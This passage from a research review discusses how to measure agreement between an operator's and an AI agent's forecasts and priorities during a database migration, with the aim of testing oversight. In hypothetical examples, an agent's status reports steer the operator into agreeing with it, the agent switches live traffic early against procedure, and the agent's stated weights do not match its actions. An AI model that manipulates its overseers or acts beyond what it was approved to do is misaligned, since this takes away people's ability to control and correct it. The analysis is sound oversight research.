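| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Questionnaires with rating scales | −0.05 | 0.39 |

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus corrected these correlations for unreliable measurement, but each correlation is based on only three to nine studies. They recommend methods that capture how knowledge fits together, because only those methods predicted how well team members worked together. But rating scales predicted performance at least as well, so the best method may depend on what a company wants to predict. All of the studies measured similarity, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus couldn't examine whether accuracy mattered in the same way.

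*Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability* (Resick, Murase and colleagues, 2010) compared three measures of mental models. Fifty-six teams of four students ran a city in a computer game until an earthquake struck it. The students then rated how the main decisions were related, ranked them by priority, and rated the importance of each. The three measures hardly agreed, although they covered the same decisions. Only the network built from the ratings of how decisions were related predicted how well teams adapted and performed.

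This result is a reason for caution about projection congruence, because asking for weights on objectives is similar to asking for importance ratings. Two people can agree that speed and avoiding downtime both matter without agreeing on what to do when the copy stalls. However, the result isn't conclusive, because the students filled in the measures after two of the three rounds that followed the earthquake. Their success at adapting may therefore have shaped their mental models as well as resulted from them.

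Resick and colleagues also found that the quality of a team's mental models mattered most to adaptation when members' models differed, and was unrelated to it when they were very similar. The benefits of similarity and accuracy therefore don't simply add up, which makes it harder to say that a team's models should have both. The same could be true of forecasts, so a company would have to test congruence and accuracy together as well as separately.

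### Explicable, predictable and legible plans

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines three robotics measures that compare an agent's plan with what a person expects.

| Measure | Definition | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | How close a plan is to what the observer expects, given a known goal | The agent waits for approval, as the operator thought it would |
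| Predictability | How few ways of continuing the plan remain open, given a known goal | After the first batch, only one order of copying the others makes sense |
| Legibility | How far the agent's behaviour narrows down its possible goals | The agent's first commands could only be part of a rollback |

A plan can be explicable without being predictable. If the agent could sensibly copy the batches in ten different orders, each order would be explicable, but the operator couldn't predict which one it would choose. Chakraborti and colleagues add that a plan can look explicable or predictable even when the observer is mistaken about the agent's goal. For example, an agent that cares only about speed would still wait for approval on any night when approval arrived quickly. The operator would see the behaviour they expected and not learn that the agent's priorities differed from their own, so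 a tester needs to compare the operator's and agent's weights as well as the futures they expect.

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) assumes that people understand a plan by assigning each action to a larger task. It trains a model on people's task labels and uses it to score the explicability of new plans. Chakraborti and colleagues object that someone can label every action without having expected the plan. An operator could correctly label a command "switching traffic" and still be surprised by it. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) instead models people's scores as a function of the distance between the robot's plan and the plan they expected, which is closer to projection congruence.

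Sreedharan and colleagues model a person who considers several possible descriptions of the agent, including "unknown", which gives every behaviour the same small probability. Explicability is the total probability the person gives to all the descriptions except "unknown" after seeing what the agent did.

Suppose the operator gives a 60% chance that the agent is cautious, 30% that it puts the deadline first and 10% to "unknown". The agent then deletes last night's backup. The operator thinks a cautious agent would do this 1% of the time and a deadline-driven one 2% of the time. If "unknown" treats ten possible actions as equally likely, the deletion has a 10% chance under it. Multiplying each chance by its starting probability gives 0.006, 0.006 and 0.01. The probability of "unknown" therefore rises from 10% to 0.01/0.022, or about 45%, and explicability falls from 90% to 55%. The "something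 else" option in a list of futures similarly lets an operator express doubt about their whole picture of the agent.

Explicability and related measures mainly help an agent choose what to do, while projection congruence doesn't determine whether the agent or the person should change. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes how a robot can either pick a plan that the person expects, even if it isn't the best one, or keep the best plan and explain it so that the person's expectations change. In the migration, the distance would fall if the agent either agreed to wait or persuaded the operator that switching early was fine.

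### Studies that come close

A direct test of projection congruence would compare forecasts made by a person and an AI at the same moment. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) did part of this. Participants made decisions before seeing an AI mission computer's decisions, and the researchers measured how often the two agreed. People agreed with the AI more often when they knew more about the conditions behind the decision.

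The AI in that experiment was always right, so agreeing with it was the same as being right, and the result can't show whether agreement has value of its own. The researchers also compared single decisions, so two people who chose the same option with 51% and 99% confidence would have counted as equally close to the AI.

Other studies compare priorities. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The coefficient compares a person's ranking of possible courses of events with the ranking a reward formula would produce, so the person never has to put a number on how much each objective matters. This could help because choosing those numbers can be hard. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) had practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a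 simple spacecraft-landing game, and describes even that as difficult.

Researchers commonly use less precise methods. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2025 review, reports that they measure the match between people's expectations and an AI's behaviour through surveys, observation and performance analysis. In November, *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* (2026) still treated how to measure such a match systematically in software teams as an open question.

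### Who lists the futures

The list of options a tester offers can change the probabilities people give. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) found in five studies that people's probabilities are biased towards equal shares for each option they are shown. The paper suggests that people start from equal shares and don't adjust far enough. Knowing more about the subject reduced the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, used 603 people to repeat four experiments from an earlier paper on the effect. They mostly confirmed it but found it weaker and more dependent on context.

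Suppose the operator's answers are weighted 70% on real belief and 30% on an even split across the listed futures. An operator who believes an early switch has a 10% chance would answer 14.5% if the list had four futures (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1/4). If the tester split the early switch into three versions, making six futures, the operator's answers for those three would add up to 22% (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 3/6), even though the operator's beliefs about the agent were the same.

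When both the operator and the agent have this bias, it also makes their congruence look higher than it is. If the agent's stated forecast drifted towards equal shares by the same amount as the operator's, a true distance of 0.5 would shrink to 0.35. Resumed copies don't have this problem because nobody asks them for probabilities.

Adding "something else" to a list of outcomes doesn't fully make up for missing outcomes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) reports that when researchers remove some causes of a fault from a list, people don't move all of the missing probability to "all other". An operator whose list leaves out early switching would probably assign too little probability to "something else", partly because early switching wouldn't come to mind.

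The best remedy is to have the operator and a copy of the agent each write a list before seeing anyone else's, rather than leave the list to the tester. The tester can then combine their lists and add anything else that the resumed copies did. The original lists are worth keeping because an operator who gives an early switch 10% only after reading it on the combined list is less prepared than one who thought of it unprompted. The tester can also give a second group of operators a list that is divided differently. If the distance changes a lot, it mainly reflects the choice of list.

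The futures also need definitions that anyone can check. "Switches traffic" could mean that the first customer has reached the new server or that all of them have. If the operator and the agent use different definitions, the distance between their expectations might reflect only that difference.

### Whether stated weights guide action

An agent might state a weight of 0.6 for avoiding downtime and then act as if only the deadline mattered. Agents often break rules they have correctly written down, so there is little reason to think their stated weights are more reliable. People may not follow their stated weights either.

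Weights are also ambiguous unless the tester says how large a change in each objective they apply to. "Speed matters twice as much as cost" could refer to saving five minutes or five hours. The tester should describe the best and worst realistic results for each objective, such as finishing at six or at noon, and ask how much it would be worth to go from the worst to the best.

Suppose a database engineer scores each future from 0 to 1 on the three objectives, and the tester applies each side's weights to the scores.

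| Future | Speed, no downtime, low cost | Total with operator's weights | Total with agent's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Switch live traffic | 1.0, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Roll back | 0, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Ask for help | 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

Switching ranks last under the operator's weights and first under the agent's. The operator and agent would agree on which future is better in only two of the six pairs. On another night, when approval was immediate and waiting scored best on every objective, both would rank waiting first, even though their weights had not changed. So a distance of 0.4 between their weights may be serious or harmless, depending on the options.

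The tester can also use the table to check whether the stated weights match the choices the operator and agent make. The tester can ask the operator to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as opening two hours late with every record or opening on time with 20,000 missing. For the agent, the tester can restart copies in situations that force the same choice. If the choices fit different weights from the stated ones, the tester should use the weights that fit the choices. This takes many more copies, and the agent may not have consistent weights to find. Inconsistent choices would also be useful to know about, because an operator can't agree with priorities that change from one hour to the next.

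### Forecasts that expire

The agent may revise its plan several times while the operator fills in five probabilities and three weights. Lou and colleagues therefore recommend measuring congruence repeatedly to see whether it settles, drifts or swings back and forth.

In a rehearsal, the tester can freeze the agent while the operator answers, so the comparison is fair for that moment. To find out how long the result lasts, the tester can keep the operator's 2:00 forecast and compare it with copies of the agent restarted from 2:15, 2:30 and 3:00. If the distance between the forecast and the copies grows from 0.1 to 0.5 within the hour, checking once an hour is not enough.

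Repeating the measurement also shows whose forecast changed. Suppose that at midnight the operator's forecast was (0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1) and the copies gave (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05), a distance of 0.05. By two o'clock the distance is 0.5. The operator's forecast has moved by 0.1 since midnight and the agent's by 0.6, so the agent changed its plan after the stall and the operator didn't notice. The company should look at how the agent reports changes of plan.

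The measure is still impractical during a real migration at full speed, because an operator who spends the night answering questions isn't supervising. It is more realistic to ask only before steps that are hard to undo, and to have the agent pause while the operator answers. Operators can also give conditional forecasts in advance, such as what the agent will do if the copy stalls with two hours left. These forecasts go out of date more slowly because they don't depend on that night's plan, although an update to the agent can still invalidate them.

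### Agreement without oversight

Lou and colleagues raise the most serious problem themselves. They argue that an operator can share an agent's understanding of a task and still have lost control of the agent, because the way it makes decisions has changed where the operator can't see. They call this oversight decoupling.

Agreement can even result from the agent's influence on the operator. Suppose the agent describes an early switch as routine in its status reports. By three o'clock the operator has read several of them, gives the switch a 60% chance and has come to value speed as much as the agent does. Both distances are now close to zero, but the operator no longer acts as a check on the agent, and the company's procedure still forbids the switch. Lou and colleagues describe how this influence can reinforce itself when the agent learns from human responses that its own earlier outputs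 have shaped.

The operator and the agent may also agree about what will happen but not about who is allowed to decide it. Lou and colleagues note that a shared understanding of the task doesn't guarantee shared expectations about how much initiative the agent should take. An operator might predict the switch correctly but assume that the agent will ask first, when it has permission to go ahead.

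*Meaningful human control* (2021) lists compatible representations of the situation as one of several properties a system needs if people are to control it. It says these representations should include the human reasons the system is supposed to respond to, and that both sides should update them as those reasons change. On this view, low congruence is a problem worth investigating, but high congruence doesn't show that people control the system, because the other properties must also be checked.

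A tester can make some of those checks with the same data. If the distance fell only because the operator moved 0.5 towards the agent, someone should find out whether the operator learned a fact or just got used to the idea. An engineer who hasn't read the agent's reports can make an independent forecast and state the company's priorities. If the operator and agent agree with each other but not with the engineer, their agreement is less reassuring.

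Testers need to test the operator's control separately, however. In some rehearsals, they can make the early switch clearly harmful and see whether the operator stops it. Lou and colleagues also suggest requiring the agent to get fresh authorisation before it commits resources irreversibly, goes beyond its original task or delegates part of it. Blocking the agent from switching traffic without approval would protect customers even if the operator's forecast was completely wrong.

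This reply limits how useful the measure is. A company that set a target for congruence, or rewarded its agent for it, could end up with an agent that is good at persuading operators, or one that defers to an operator who is wrong about whether the records will arrive in time. Using the distance to decide where to look would be safer.

### What validation would require

A useful measure should first give similar results when nothing relevant has changed. To check this, the tester could split 40 copies into two groups of 20 and compare the distances they produce, have two people prepare the list of futures separately, and question the same operator twice about equivalent situations. If the distances vary as much across these repeats as they do between good and bad nights, the measure is too noisy to use.

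Researchers next need an experiment in which the agent is sometimes wrong. They could vary the agent's accuracy and the operator's information independently, so that some pairs agree and are right, some agree and are wrong, and some disagree. They could then test whether congruence predicts late interventions or missing records better than the operator's and agent's accuracy alone. If it doesn't, companies could score each forecast without comparing the two. Resick and colleagues' study is a good model because it measured the same teams in several ways and then checked which measures were predictive.

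If congruence correlated with performance at 0.26, the average that Bakdash's team found for measures of situation awareness, such an experiment would need about 114 pairs of operator and agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. Showing that congruence adds something beyond accuracy would probably take more pairs. The researchers should choose the outcomes, the list of futures and the distance measure beforehand, so that they can't pick the most favourable combination afterwards.

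A correlation wouldn't show that improving congruence helps. To test that, researchers could show the agent's forecast to a random half of the operators before a decision and check whether they intervene at better moments than the others, including on nights when the forecast is wrong. Researchers would need to repeat at least part of the experiment after a major update to the agent.
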